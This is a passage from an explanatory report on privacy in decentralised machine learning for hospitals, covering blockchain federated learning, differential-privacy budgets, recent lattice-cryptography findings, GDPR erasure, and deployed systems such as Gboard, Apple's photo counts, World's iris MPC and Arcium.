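The parameter $\gamma$, set between 1 and 2, controls how strongly the payment favours high scores. If two clients score 1 and 2, they receive a third and two thirds of the reward at $\gamma = 1$, and a fifth and four fifths at $\gamma = 2$. The threat model includes fake (Sybil) identities, poisoned updates and a coordinator who leaves out good updates, but that does not mean the system can detect them. A client who submits the same update from three accounts could collect three shares, and Balla and Lalis acknowledge that deposits do not guarantee fair rewards when there are Sybil identities.

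In tests with up to 200 clients on MNIST, AuditFL exactly matched the accuracy of ordinary federated learning, about 89%. Accuracy changed by only a few tenths of a point when up to half of the updates were missing, unavailable or malformed. The tests did not include correctly formatted poisoned updates. Twelve rounds with 200 clients took 5,026 transactions and 829.7 million units of gas, the measure by which Ethereum charges for computation. At the prices Tertulino and colleagues assume, that is about $50,000 on Ethereum or $250 on Arbitrum.

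An auditor can download the updates, repeat the calculation and compare the result with the coordinator's. This takes less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but it exposes every update to the auditor, who could try gradient inversion. Balla and Lalis implement neither DP nor MPC, but describe DP and secure aggregation as compatible additions. However, secure aggregation would prevent the coordinator from scoring individual updates and the auditor from checking the scores.

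Gossip networks can keep a shared record without sending every model to a ledger. In *Secure Decentralized Federated Learning via Gossip and Virtual Voting* (Taherpour and Wang, 2026), neighbours exchange models and sign a receipt for each one. Some nodes collect the receipts and use them to work out how each participant would have voted on a model's origin, so participants don't have to send votes. The design still works if just under a third of these nodes are malicious, and it tolerates lazy participants who resend old updates.

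The vote confirms who created a model but doesn't show that the model is harmless, so each node also uses its own private data to test the models it receives and discards those that behave unusually. With 15 nodes, the combined checks caught about 96% of invalid models and wrongly rejected fewer than 0.4% of good ones. With 50 nodes, accuracy on MNIST was 98.4%, compared with 95.4% for gossip without such checks. The protocol includes neither DP nor MPC, and its tests work only if neighbours can read and run one another's models.

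*iGRAIL* (Das, Banerjee and Mohanty, 2026) describes a design that uses DP. Hospitals add noise during local training, and a blockchain checks that each update is recent, unaltered and from an authorised sender. On diabetes data, stronger privacy settings cut ε by 87.5% with a limited loss of accuracy. But that could mean a drop from 8 to 1 or from 80 to 10, so the percentage alone does not show how well the system protects patients. The paper also acknowledges that cryptographic checks cannot detect a harmful update from an authorised hospital.

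### Correct training on invented data

As with MPC committees, a public ledger helps settle disputes about who sent what and when. Its fixed order also stops participants from copying others' answers after the reveal, and a contract can pay for the work without relying on the coordinator. A few hospitals that know one another could get most of these benefits from signed messages and a shared log, without paying blockchain fees.

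None of these proofs can show that the patients exist. A hospital could invent 1,000 records, train on them correctly, clip the update, add the right noise and prove every step. The proofs would still be valid because they cover only the calculation. Even a proof of the entire training run would show only that the update came from the dataset the hospital had committed to. Checking the update against a test set may catch carelessly invented data, but it will miss hidden behaviour that appears only for inputs the test set lacks.

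Evidence that data are real has to come from outside the network. A laboratory could sign its results as it produces them, or a regulator could compare a sample of the training records with patients' files. A network of twenty licensed hospitals could arrange such inspections. In an open network of anonymous participants, inspectors would not know whom to inspect. The network can still limit how much each account influences the model, but it cannot establish that the account's data are genuine.

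## What happens to private material on a ledger that cannot be erased?

The hashes, votes and updates used to settle disputes on a blockchain stay readable long after the disputes are over. A patient treated at 20 may want the diagnosis kept secret for another 60 years, but an attacker in 2046 can still download anything the twenty hospitals post today, and will have better attacks, faster computers and twenty more years of other data to compare it with.

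### What the hospitals could post

| Material | What a later reader could do with it | Safe on a public ledger? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw updates | Run gradient inversion, including attacks that don't exist yet | No |
| Updates with partial noise | Attack each one separately, before the noise adds up | No |
| Updates with full local DP noise | Learn no more than ε and δ allow | Yes, if every posting counts towards the budget |
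| Ciphertexts (encrypted data) | Read them if the encryption fails or the key leaks | Only if the contents will be harmless by then |
| Secret shares | Rebuild the data from any $t + 1$ of them | Only if no more than $t$ ever become readable |
| Hashes | Test guesses about the contents | Yes, with a long random number mixed in |
| The final model | Try membership inference for as long as they like | Yes, if trained with DP and counted in the budget |

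Partial noise, where each user adds only a share of the noise needed, fails on a ledger because it protects only the sum of the updates, and the ledger shows each one. With 100 users and a target of ε = 1 at δ = 0.00001 for the sum, the ε for a single posted update is above 10.

Nobody can run a good hash backwards, but anyone can hash guesses and look for a match. A record with 0 to 10 illnesses and a stay of 1 to 365 days has only 4,015 possible values, which a laptop can test almost instantly. Even long texts can be guessable. In November 2026, the cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson posted a hash of the 16-word title of an unreleased Anthropic paper so that he could later prove he had known it. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *Now It Can Be Told* that Michael DeBono recovered the title by having two AI models guess plausible ones.

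To stop outsiders from guessing the data behind a hash, a hospital can add a long random number to the data before hashing it and keep that number off the ledger. If it later deletes both the data and the number, nobody can test guesses against the hash any more.

A Pedersen commitment hides a hospital's update even from someone with unlimited computing power. It binds the hospital to that update only because the hospital cannot find another one that fits the same commitment. A large quantum computer could find one, and an old commitment would then no longer prove which update the hospital had sent, though it would still keep the update hidden.

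The ledger also shows who took part. If an HIV study's contract pays a patient's account, anyone who knows whose account it is can tell that the patient was in the study, without a membership inference attack.

### A new model every week

The DP guarantee does not rely on a key or on limits to computing power, so the noise in a published model will protect patients as well in 2046 as it does today, provided that nobody kept a copy of the noise. However, the number of releases grows. If the hospitals retrain on the same patients every week and post each model, an attacker can compare 52 models after a year.

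Simple addition gives a total of $52\varepsilon$. Advanced composition often gives a smaller total, because 52 releases are very unlikely all to leak in the same direction. For $k$ releases, one form of the rule is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')} + \frac{k\varepsilon^2}{2}$$

where $\delta'$ is an extra allowance for failure, on top of the releases' own δ values. With $\delta'$ = 0.00001, the totals are as follows.

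| ε of each weekly model | One year, simple addition | One year, advanced | Ten years, simple addition | Ten years, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 26 | 6.1 |
| 0.1 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 52 | 13.5 |
| 0.5 | 26 | 23.8 | 260 | 120 |
| 1 | 52 | 60.6 | 520 | 369 |

Both totals are valid upper limits, so the hospitals can use whichever is smaller. At ε = 1 per week, simple addition gives the smaller total for the first year. Advanced composition helps most when there are many releases and each reveals little.

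The year's total stays at ε = 1 if each model has an ε of no more than 0.019 by simple addition, or 0.028 by the advanced rule. For a weekly count of patients with diabetes, the Laplace noise would then have a standard deviation of about 74 or 50 patients respectively, compared with 1.4 for a single release. Gaussian noise with an exact accountant would reduce the standard deviation to about 27 (at δ = 0.00001), which is still too large for a count of patients with a rare disease to be useful.

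A better remedy is to use each patient's record only once. The hospitals could start from last week's model and train it only on patients discharged since then. Earlier patients would affect the new model only through the old one, which is already public, so no more of their privacy budget would be used. Each patient would use only one week's ε, however long the project ran, unless they were admitted again.

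### Who could enforce the budget

A smart contract could track the privacy budget. The hospitals would register a dataset with a limit, say ε = 4 in total, and the contract would approve a training job only if enough of the budget remained. However, the contract can refuse only jobs submitted to it, so a hospital that holds its own records can train on them elsewhere and publish the result.

In outsourced learning, the servers can enforce the limit. Opening a result takes at least $t + 1$ servers. If at most $t$ are corrupt, at least one honest server has to agree, and it can check the contract first. In federated learning, each hospital would have to keep its own count and stop sending updates when the budget ran out.

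The contract still cannot verify a job's stated ε unless the job comes with a proof that it added enough noise. A patient with records at two hospitals may also lose privacy through two separate budgets. To find such patients, the hospitals would need a shared identifier, which creates another privacy risk.

Public records of DP budgets would at least let outsiders add them up. In September 2025 the US standards agency, NIST, released a draft report on a community-driven registry of DP deployments. A registry can show that a data holder has exceeded its budget, but the data holder still decides whether to stop.

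### Encrypted data and later decryption

An attacker can save encrypted messages now and decrypt them once somebody breaks the encryption. If the messages are on a public ledger, the attacker doesn't need to intercept them. The hospitals can switch to stronger encryption for new messages, but the old ciphertexts stay on the ledger.

This risk became more concrete in December 2026. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on 2 December, US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The statement does not name the affected systems, but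 both companies now plan to replace their own cryptography earlier, in the first half of 2027. A blockchain can also replace its cryptography, but that will not protect anything it has already published under a broken system.

The companies say the flaws do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the replacements designed to withstand quantum computers. Some of those standards rely on lattices, and so does most homomorphic encryption. Anthropic had published separate findings about lattices on 30 November.

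### What the lattice results changed

Much of lattice cryptography uses a problem called learning with errors (LWE). Suppose the secret is the pair of numbers 3 and 5. The system calculates a sum such as 2 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 41 and adds a small error, then publishes the multipliers 2 and 7 with the altered result, which might be 42. Two such equations would reveal both numbers if the results were exact, but nobody knows a fast way to find the secret when there are errors and hundreds of unknowns.

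Every equation needs its own list of random multipliers, which takes a lot of space. Ring-LWE saves space by deriving many lists from one. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (−4, 1, 2, 3) when each number moves one place to the right and the number that wraps around changes sign. The length of the list is called the degree. Module-LWE combines several such lists, and the number of lists is called the rank. This regular structure makes the systems much faster, but it also gives an attacker something to exploit.

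Anthropic's attack does exploit it. Unreleased Claude models found the method, as Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reported. It is a quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems, including some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, and for a fixed rank its running time grows with the degree $n$ as

$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

This is called quasi-polynomial time. If the exponent were exactly $\log_2 n$, doubling the degree from 1,024 to 2,048 would raise the number of operations from $2^{100}$ to $2^{121}$. An attack that takes $2^n$ operations would go from $2^{1024}$ to $2^{2048}$. Making the lists longer therefore adds much less security against a quantum computer than cryptographers had believed.

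The real attack needs far more resources than this simple formula implies. Anthropic shared the work in mid-November with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), breaking even the smallest versions of two NIST standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, would take far more than $2^{1000}$ quantum operations. Older attacks on these standards would take many fewer operations, and even those are far out of reach. The panel expects the new attack to improve but doesn't know whether any improvement will make it practical.

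NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it urged organisations to adopt them faster. Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, saw no imminent danger either, but concluded before the paper came out that structured lattices could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. He expects the field to fall back on unstructured lattices, which need larger keys. In June, the cr.yp.to blog (2026) had already objected that a well-known proof of Ring-LWE's hardness starts from an assumption about ideal lattices that no expert would now recommend relying on.

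### Whether homomorphic encryption is affected

The homomorphic schemes common in machine learning belong to the family that the attack targets. They mostly rely on Ring-LWE. They typically use the sign-changing structure described above, with a degree that is a power of two (da1729, 2025). Ryan (2026) writes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack exploits this structure when the degree is extremely large.

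The attack needs a large quantum computer, so it does not mean anyone can decrypt the hospitals' data. Anthropic found no improvement in attacks that run on ordinary computers, though CIRG mentions separate work that slightly speeds up such attacks on structured lattices. Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption, wrote in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that threatening today's deployed systems would take resources "of astronomical proportions".

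However, CIRG's cost estimate and NIST's statement cover the NIST standards, which do not include homomorphic encryption. ML-KEM, one of those standards, keeps its degree at 256 and reaches higher security levels by raising the rank. Aaronson noted in an update, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, that the attack's cost rises steeply with the rank. Homomorphic schemes usually have a rank of one and a degree in the thousands or tens of thousands, so they grow by raising the degree, which is where the new attack gains most. Ryan adds that the size of the errors and of the numbers in use also strongly affects whether an attack succeeds, and homomorphic schemes use unusually large numbers compared with their errors.

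They are therefore more exposed to an improved attack than ML-KEM is, and need a separate estimate of how much computation an attack would take. Until cryptographers produce one, the hospitals could reasonably use homomorphic encryption for a training run on a rented server that deletes the ciphertexts afterwards. The hospitals should not post encrypted patient records publicly, where anyone could keep a copy.

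CIRG recommends combining schemes that use different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. The hospitals could wrap homomorphic ciphertexts in a second kind of encryption for storage, but a server has to remove that wrapping before it can compute on them. CIRG also recommends building systems that can switch schemes quickly, but switching protects only data that the hospitals have not yet posted.

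### Secret shares and the keys around them

Secret sharing keeps a secret safe permanently if no more than $t$ shares ever become readable. Faster computers do not change this, because the security does not depend on a problem being hard to compute.

If a hospital splits a record into shares for three servers and posts all the shares on the ledger in encrypted form, anyone who later breaks the encryption can rebuild the record. Creating new shares for each epoch would not help, because the old ones would still be on the ledger. Sending the shares over private connections is better, although an attacker who recorded all the connections and later broke their encryption could also rebuild the record.

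Preprocessing adds another weak point, because anyone who learns the random numbers in a Beaver triple can combine them with the values the servers revealed and read the secrets. Servers that make Beaver triples without a dealer often use homomorphic encryption. If a network posts both the encrypted preparation and the revealed values to the ledger so that it can prove who cheated, a later break of the encryption would expose the records. The network should therefore post evidence about cheating only when there is a dispute, and preferably only the part that settles it.

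Masked updates have the same problem. In secure aggregation, each pair of users derives its masks from a key exchange, and a large quantum computer could break the kind used in the standard protocol. An attacker who reconstructed these masks and also removed the private masks that the server learns during the round could recover every user's update. Only partial noise would then protect each update. DECOR's correlated noise is vulnerable in the same way if neighbours exchange their seeds over a connection secured by this kind of key exchange. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for replacing these key exchanges.

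### The right to erasure

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to have their personal data corrected (Article 16) or erased (Article 17), with exceptions that include some scientific research. A ledger nobody can alter conflicts with both rights, as Privacy World's *From Blocks to Rights* (2025) explains.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, issued draft guidance on this in April 2025 and adopted the final version, *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies*, in July 2026. The law firm Slaughter and May reports in *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* that very little changed from the draft, and that the board refused to accept a blockchain's technical difficulties as an excuse for breaking the law. Arthur Cox's *Personal Data on the Chain* notes that many of the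 draft's 16 recommendations restate existing principles, such as processing no more personal data than necessary.

Some respondents to the draft complained that it banned public blockchains. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) treated that complaint as unrelated to the guidelines' substance. But it kept its preference for permissioned blockchains, which only approved parties can run, because they make it easier to settle who is responsible for what. A ledger run by the twenty hospitals would also have a practical advantage, since its operators could agree to delete an old entry.

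### Which of this material is personal data

The right to erasure applies only to personal data. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal data for the organisation that can decode them, but not for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The case concerned written comments that an EU banking authority had passed to a consultancy under code numbers, so applying it to machine learning is an inference.

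By that reasoning, a single secret share is probably not personal data for a server that cannot realistically obtain the others, though it remains personal data for the hospital that holds the original record. It is harder to argue that encrypted shares on a public ledger are not personal data, because the GDPR's test also depends on how technology may develop.

Model updates may or may not be anonymous. The EDPS notes that federated learning reduces privacy risks, but that alone does not make the updates anonymous. In the Swedish hospital pilot, the privacy authority thought that shared parameters might expose patients. An update with full local DP noise and a small ε is much easier to defend as anonymous than a raw one, but the GDPR does not specify how small ε must be. PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026) reports that the EDPB adopted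 separate guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026. Hospitals would need to check any DP design against them.

In a December 2024 opinion, the EDPB said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data, or of obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. Regulators judge this case by case. A language model that reproduces patients' notes would not qualify. A strong user-level DP guarantee would be good evidence that a model is anonymous, though an ε of 10 might need justification.

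If a posted model does count as personal data, retraining it without the patient who objects can reveal more about that patient. Suppose the model is just the average stay of 20 patients, and it falls from 6 days to 5 when one patient withdraws. Anyone can compare the two versions and work out that this patient stayed 20 × 6 − 19 × 5 = 25 days. DP limits what such a comparison can reveal, but both releases count towards the privacy budget.

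The hospitals would do better to keep models and updates on servers they control, and to post to the ledger only hashes computed with a random number. When a patient withdraws, the hospitals can delete the old model, the patient's updates and the random numbers, and the hashes left on the ledger will be useless to an attacker. They cannot delete copies that others have already downloaded, so they should also limit who can download the models and updates.

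## What do the systems now running protect?

Google and Apple apply DP to data from people's phones. World, an identity network linked to a blockchain, uses MPC to check whether a new member's iris is already in its database. Arcium's MPC nodes run computations for applications on the Solana blockchain. Its newer product, Blackthorn, runs language models in trusted hardware (processors that isolate a computation from the machine's owner).

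| System | What it computes | Who could read the inputs | What limits the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's keyboard, 2024 | Models that predict the next word | Google's server, one phone's update at a time; for two models, only sums | DP, with ε from 0.994 to 13.69 |
| Google's keyboard, 2026 | The same | Anyone who defeats the trusted hardware | DP, with ε below 4.7 in the best model tested |
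| Apple's photo scenes | Counts of what people photograph at each place | Anyone with both servers' keys, though each report contains some noise | DP, with ε = 1 |
| World | Whether an iris is already enrolled | Any two of three operators together | A yes-or-no answer, without noise |
| Arcium's network | Private payments at launch | Enough colluding nodes | Each application's own rules |
| Blackthorn | Language models' answers | Anyone who defeats the GPU's protection, or enough colluding nodes | Nothing; the user receives the full answer |

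### Google's keyboard models

Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, suggests words using small neural networks. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty of them, with roughly 2 to 6 million parameters each. In every training round, at least 6,500 phones compute updates from what their owners typed, clip those updates and send them to Google's server, which adds the noise.

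Google cannot choose phones at random, because a phone takes part only while it is charging and on an unmetered network. Google therefore uses DP-FTRL, which adds noise to the running total of all updates and does not need random sampling. The privacy loss depends on how many rounds a phone joins and how far apart those rounds are, so a timer keeps each phone out for two to six days after it contributes.

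Most of these Gboard models had weaker input privacy than Capano and colleagues suggest when they describe the updates as masked and noisy. Google used secure aggregation for only two of them, US English and European Spanish, and found it notably slower. For the others, the server received each phone's update separately and without noise. Even for those two, it received the exact sum of the updates. DP protected users from people who later obtained the model, but not from Google's server.

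The output guarantees are unusually well documented. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports ε between 0.994 and 13.69 for more than 30 models, at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee covers everything one device contributes, so it is weaker for a person who types on two phones. The calculation also leaves out the privacy lost through a modest amount of tuning. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, a catalogue of published privacy settings by the blogger Ted, gives ε between 0.69 and 10.61 for Gboard. These lower figures don't mean stronger protection, because they use a larger δ of 10⁻⁵.

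A large population makes a strong guarantee much easier. Google states privacy loss as a single number, ρ, from a variant called zero-concentrated DP (zCDP). A simple rule, which slightly overstates ε, converts it:

$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

Xu and colleagues estimated that 0.83 million devices were available for the Portuguese model in Portugal and 16.6 million in Brazil. One device could contribute to 8 of 530 rounds in Portugal, where ρ was 1.86, but to only 3 of 3,600 rounds in Brazil, where ρ was 0.45. Google later reduced the Brazilian model's ε to 0.994 by using more than 12,000 devices per round, letting each take part at most twice, and correlating the noise between rounds more efficiently.

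These models lost almost no usefulness. In live tests, people picked the private US English model's suggestions 0.39% less often than its non-private predecessor's, but its accuracy was 0.11% higher. In five European countries, where the private networks replaced simpler statistical models, people picked suggestions 3% to 8% more often. This is a far better result than VaultGemma's, but predicting the next word on a keyboard mostly requires common phrases, and Google had first trained the models on public web text.

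### Why Google now uploads the typing data itself

Google has since changed how it trains Gboard models. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao et al., 2026) describes a production system in which phones upload encrypted training data instead of model updates, and trusted hardware on Google's servers trains the models. Although the raw data now leave the phone, Google still calls this federated learning, under a broader definition it proposed in 2024.

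The system depends on attestation, in which a processor signs a fingerprint of the exact software it is running. A phone's data pass through five steps.

1. The phone fetches an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in trusted hardware.
2. It checks that a public log lists both the key service's software and an access policy, which contains the complete training program.
3. It encrypts the data under that key, ties them to the policy, and uploads them once.
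4. A server that wants to decrypt the data has to present its attestation. The key service releases the decryption key only if the fingerprint matches the policy.
5. The program trains the model, adds the noise, and releases the result.

Anyone can read the program in the log and check how it adds noise. In the older system, phone owners could not verify what Google's server did. Attestation also takes much less computation than the zero-knowledge proofs that other designs use to show that a party added its noise correctly.

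The system also has to prevent Google from repeating a round and averaging out the noise, so the key service records the last release. For example, a program that publishes a model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206 can resume only from a state saved after round 200 or a later round.

Because all the data is collected in advance, the program can spread each phone's contributions as evenly as possible. Over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, no phone contributed more than 3 times, compared with 8 in the old system, and the shortest gap between a phone's contributions grew from 561 rounds to 1,822. The old system would have needed a noise multiplier of 9.54 instead of 5.16 to reach the same ρ of 0.232.

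More phones could take part as well. The old system trained a Japanese model for 38 days and used data from 8.5 million of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point. The new one collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Uploading is much less work for a phone than training, so it rarely gets interrupted.

Google compared the new English model with the one in production, using 3.5 million devices for each. Typing speed and how often people corrected words stayed about the same. Training took three weeks instead of two months, and ρ fell from 0.641 to 0.215. Daly and colleagues call this a privacy budget three times smaller, but ε shrinks less, from 8.3 to 4.7 by the simple conversion at δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

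These are Google's own measurements, on models of up to 10 million parameters. The operator can still see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round, so random sampling does not strengthen the guarantee. Daly and colleagues suggest shuffling the uploads, or fetching more than the program needs, to hide which ones it uses.

Google had already moved other Gboard work into trusted hardware. InfoQ (2025) reported that Gboard's search for new words, in more than 900 languages, had previously used local DP. By Ted's figures for the earlier method, each phone's report had a local ε of 10, and mixing it with other reports reduced ε to 0.32. That guarantee covered a single word, but one user could contribute 60 words in 60 days. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes another application, in which a language model inside the hardware analyses how people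 use Google's Recorder app.

### What trusted hardware costs and how it can fail

Trusted hardware is the main competitor to MPC because it is much faster. Inside the protected area, the processor works on unencrypted data at nearly its normal speed. Most of the delay comes from moving data and commands between the processor and the GPU through an encrypted staging area.

Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured the slowdown on machines with eight GPUs.

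| Model | Training method | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | Whole model | 18.0% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | LoRA | 32.3% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | Whole model | 21.0% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | LoRA | 29.7% |

A ten-hour run would therefore take about 12 to 15 hours. LoRA slows down more because it does less arithmetic per step but needs much of the same communication. Each figure comes from one run with protection on and one with it off. Both researchers work at Tinfoil, which sells confidential computing. Even so, the slowdown is far smaller than under MPC, and most MPC training experiments also use much smaller models.

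The overhead can be high when people use a finished model. The delay between tokens (words or parts of words) rose by about 1% with software adapted to the hardware, but by 118% in the worst case, when eight GPUs served one short request at a time with unadapted software. Serving many requests at once spreads the fixed delays over more work.

This speed requires a different kind of trust, because users rely on the manufacturer to have designed the processor correctly and to protect the keys that sign attestations. Side channels are a particular problem, since someone who controls the machine may learn secrets from the program's timing or memory use patterns without reading the protected memory. In *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) expect more such weaknesses to emerge and write that researchers regularly find them, citing work called SNPeek and TDXray.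 Daly and colleagues also acknowledge that current processors have security limitations.

Google now adds cryptography for some tasks in case the trusted hardware fails. In the system Gascón and Raykova describe, phones encrypt their data, the server adds up the ciphertexts, and small committees of phones help it decrypt only the total, with DP noise. Trusted hardware still attests to the server's software, but the server's memory never holds an individual phone's readable data. Each phone sends its data in a single message, whereas older secure aggregation required phones to stay online for several rounds. The system is designed for statistics about Android's on-device safety features. Because it computes sums, it cannot replace the hardware that trains Gboard's models on raw data.

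On an open blockchain network, node operators own the hardware that is meant to hide data from them. They can study a processor for months, and one successful attack could expose everything it handles. The hospitals would be safer renting trusted hardware from a provider they can identify and sue. They would still need DP in either case, because attestation confirms which program ran but not whether its output is safe to release. In Google's system, whoever writes the program is responsible for making its results anonymous.

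### Apple's photo scenes

Apple learns which kinds of photo people take at popular places by counting photos instead of training a model on them, and uses the results to choose cover pictures for its Memories feature. Apple's *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* describes the method, which applies to users who opt in to analytics and have location switched on for photos.

A phone picks one of its photos at random, chooses one category that applies to it, and pairs that category with the photo's location, such as "person" in Central Park. It writes this pair as a long list of 0s with a single 1, and flips each entry with some probability. It then splits the noisy list into two secret shares and encrypts one for each of two servers, the leader and the helper. Each server adds up the shares it receives and releases its total only if enough phones have contributed (Apple used groups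 of 150,000).

Each server also adds noise to its own total independently, so the guarantee does not depend on trusting either one. To stop a malicious phone from sending a huge number, the servers use Prio, a method for checking that a hidden list has a valid form. The system has produced counts for 4.5 million pairs of place and category.

Local DP alone had required so much noise that Apple found only the most prominent patterns. The combined system has an ε of 1 and a δ of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, according to Ted, who notes that Apple doesn't specify the privacy unit. Since each phone contributes one pair, the guarantee plausibly covers one person's contribution to one set of counts. But Apple lists exact accounting across several sets as future work, so the total privacy loss for someone who contributes repeatedly is unknown.

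The protection against Apple itself is also hard to judge, because Apple doesn't say who runs the two servers. A single phone's list stays hidden as long as no one holds both servers' keys. If Apple ran both servers, users would depend on its internal rules and on the noise their phones had added.

Some of Apple's older local DP systems use very large budgets. Ted gives an ε of 16 per user per day for learning new words typed on the keyboard. In the worst case, one day's reports could change an attacker's odds by a factor of almost nine million. Apple also removes identifiers and mixes the reports, which should make protection against outsiders stronger than this figure suggests.

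In 2025, Apple extended DP to its generative AI features. For Genmoji, which draws emoji from a written request, Apple queries phones to check whether a certain phrase has been used on them, and the phones sometimes send a random answer. Hundreds of people have to use a phrase before Apple can detect it.

Apple uses a more elaborate method to improve email summaries. It writes artificial emails with a language model and sends phones a numerical summary of each. A phone compares these with a few of its owner's recent emails and reports which is closest, adding noise to the report. Apple learns which artificial emails are chosen most often and uses them to produce training or test data. Real emails influence the model without leaving the phone. Apple gives no ε for either method, so outsiders cannot compare their privacy protection with Gboard's. Apple said at the time that it did not train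 its main models on users' private data, but it has since announced that users can opt in to training from iOS 27.

### World's iris database

World ID is meant to prove that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account, which would make Sybil identities much harder to create. A device called an orb scans a new member's eyes, and the system compares the scans with those of everyone already enrolled. *Large-Scale MPC* (Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues, 2024) presents a protocol for making this comparison without letting any one operator read the scans.

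An iris code has 12,800 positions. The protocol writes each as 1 or −1, or as 0 if something such as an eyelash hid that part of the eye. To compare two codes, it multiplies them position by position and adds up the products. For example, the codes (1, −1, 0, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1, −1) give 1 + 1 + 0 − 1 + 1 = 2. Four positions are visible in both codes, so a sum of 2 means that three agree and one differs. If the share of these visible positions that differ is below a threshold, the protocol reports a match.

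This calculation suits MPC well. With Shamir sharing among three parties, each party can do all 12,800 multiplications on its own shares, and the parties exchange messages only about the total. For a database of a million codes, this cuts the traffic from about 3 gigabytes to 2 megabytes. The parties then check the threshold with one comparison per pair of codes.

In the test, each party had eight H100s, which were top-end data-centre GPUs. The parties checked 32 people against 4.2 million stored codes in 1.94 seconds, or 4.29 billion comparisons a second. Although each pair of codes needs 12,800 multiplications and only one threshold check, the threshold checks took 81% of the time. Training a neural network requires many more non-linear steps like these checks, so World's speed doesn't show how fast MPC can train a model.

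World reported a much lower speed for its 2025 launch, 50 million "pairwise uniqueness comparisons per second", according to Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships*. This and the figure of 4.29 billion may count different things. The protocol checks both eyes in 31 rotations each, so comparing one person with another takes 62 code comparisons. Dividing 4.29 billion by 62 gives 69 million, which is reasonably close to 50 million.

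Both figures come from World or its partners. Bloemen and colleagues work for the foundation behind World and for two companies that helped develop the system, but they have published their code.

Biometric Update names the node operators as the blockchain company Nethermind, the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, the Korean institute KAIST and a centre at UC Berkeley. World's own organisations run no nodes. The operators are identifiable, but any two of the three parties in the published protocol could together rebuild every iris code, and people cannot change their irises as they can a stolen password. The protocol also assumes that the parties follow the rules, though Bloemen and colleagues say it can be adapted to resist malicious parties.

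The researchers tested the protocol on Amazon's cloud. It needs extremely fast connections, so they expected the parties' machines to sit in the same data centre. If the operators do use one data centre, users also have to trust its owner.

The protocol reveals only whether there was a match, not which stored code matched. It adds no DP noise. Noise would defeat its purpose, because the answer has to depend on whether one particular person is in the database, and DP hides that.

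### Arcium and Vana

Arcium's network went live on Solana in early 2026. According to Arcium's launch announcement, independent operators in a permissioned group ran the first nodes. The first application was Umbra, a private payments service that initially capped deposits at $500 and admitted 100 users a week. The network started with a trusted dealer, which Arcium planned to replace after final security audits. Until then, privacy also depended on the dealer's honesty, so the Cerberus protocol's promise of privacy with one honest node did not accurately describe the network at launch.

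Arcium's AI system, Blackthorn, was available as an early private test version. Arcium's claim that it "replaces hardware trust with math" is only partly true. The MPC nodes hold shares of the encryption keys, which removes the need for trusted hardware in the main processor. But the language model runs on an NVIDIA GPU in confidential mode, and Verma and Drean explain that data inside such a GPU are not encrypted. A flaw in the GPU's protection could therefore expose a user's prompts even if every node were honest. Blackthorn could run large models at practical speeds because MPC handles only the keys.

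Arcium suggests hospitals could use Blackthorn for "inference and training on patient records", but gives no example of a training run and no measurements. The title of its paper on the system, *Real-Time Trustless Confidential AI Inference* (2026), refers only to running finished models. Arcium also doesn't mention DP, so if the hospitals fine-tuned a model this way and released it, they would have to add DP to the training program themselves.

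Vana, the network whose users pooled their Reddit data, mainly promises joint ownership of models. This could give people a say in how a model is used and a share of any income, but it does not determine who can read the data during training. If a node trains on readable posts, its operator can copy them. Joint ownership doesn't provide output privacy either, so without DP, any paying customer could attempt membership inference.
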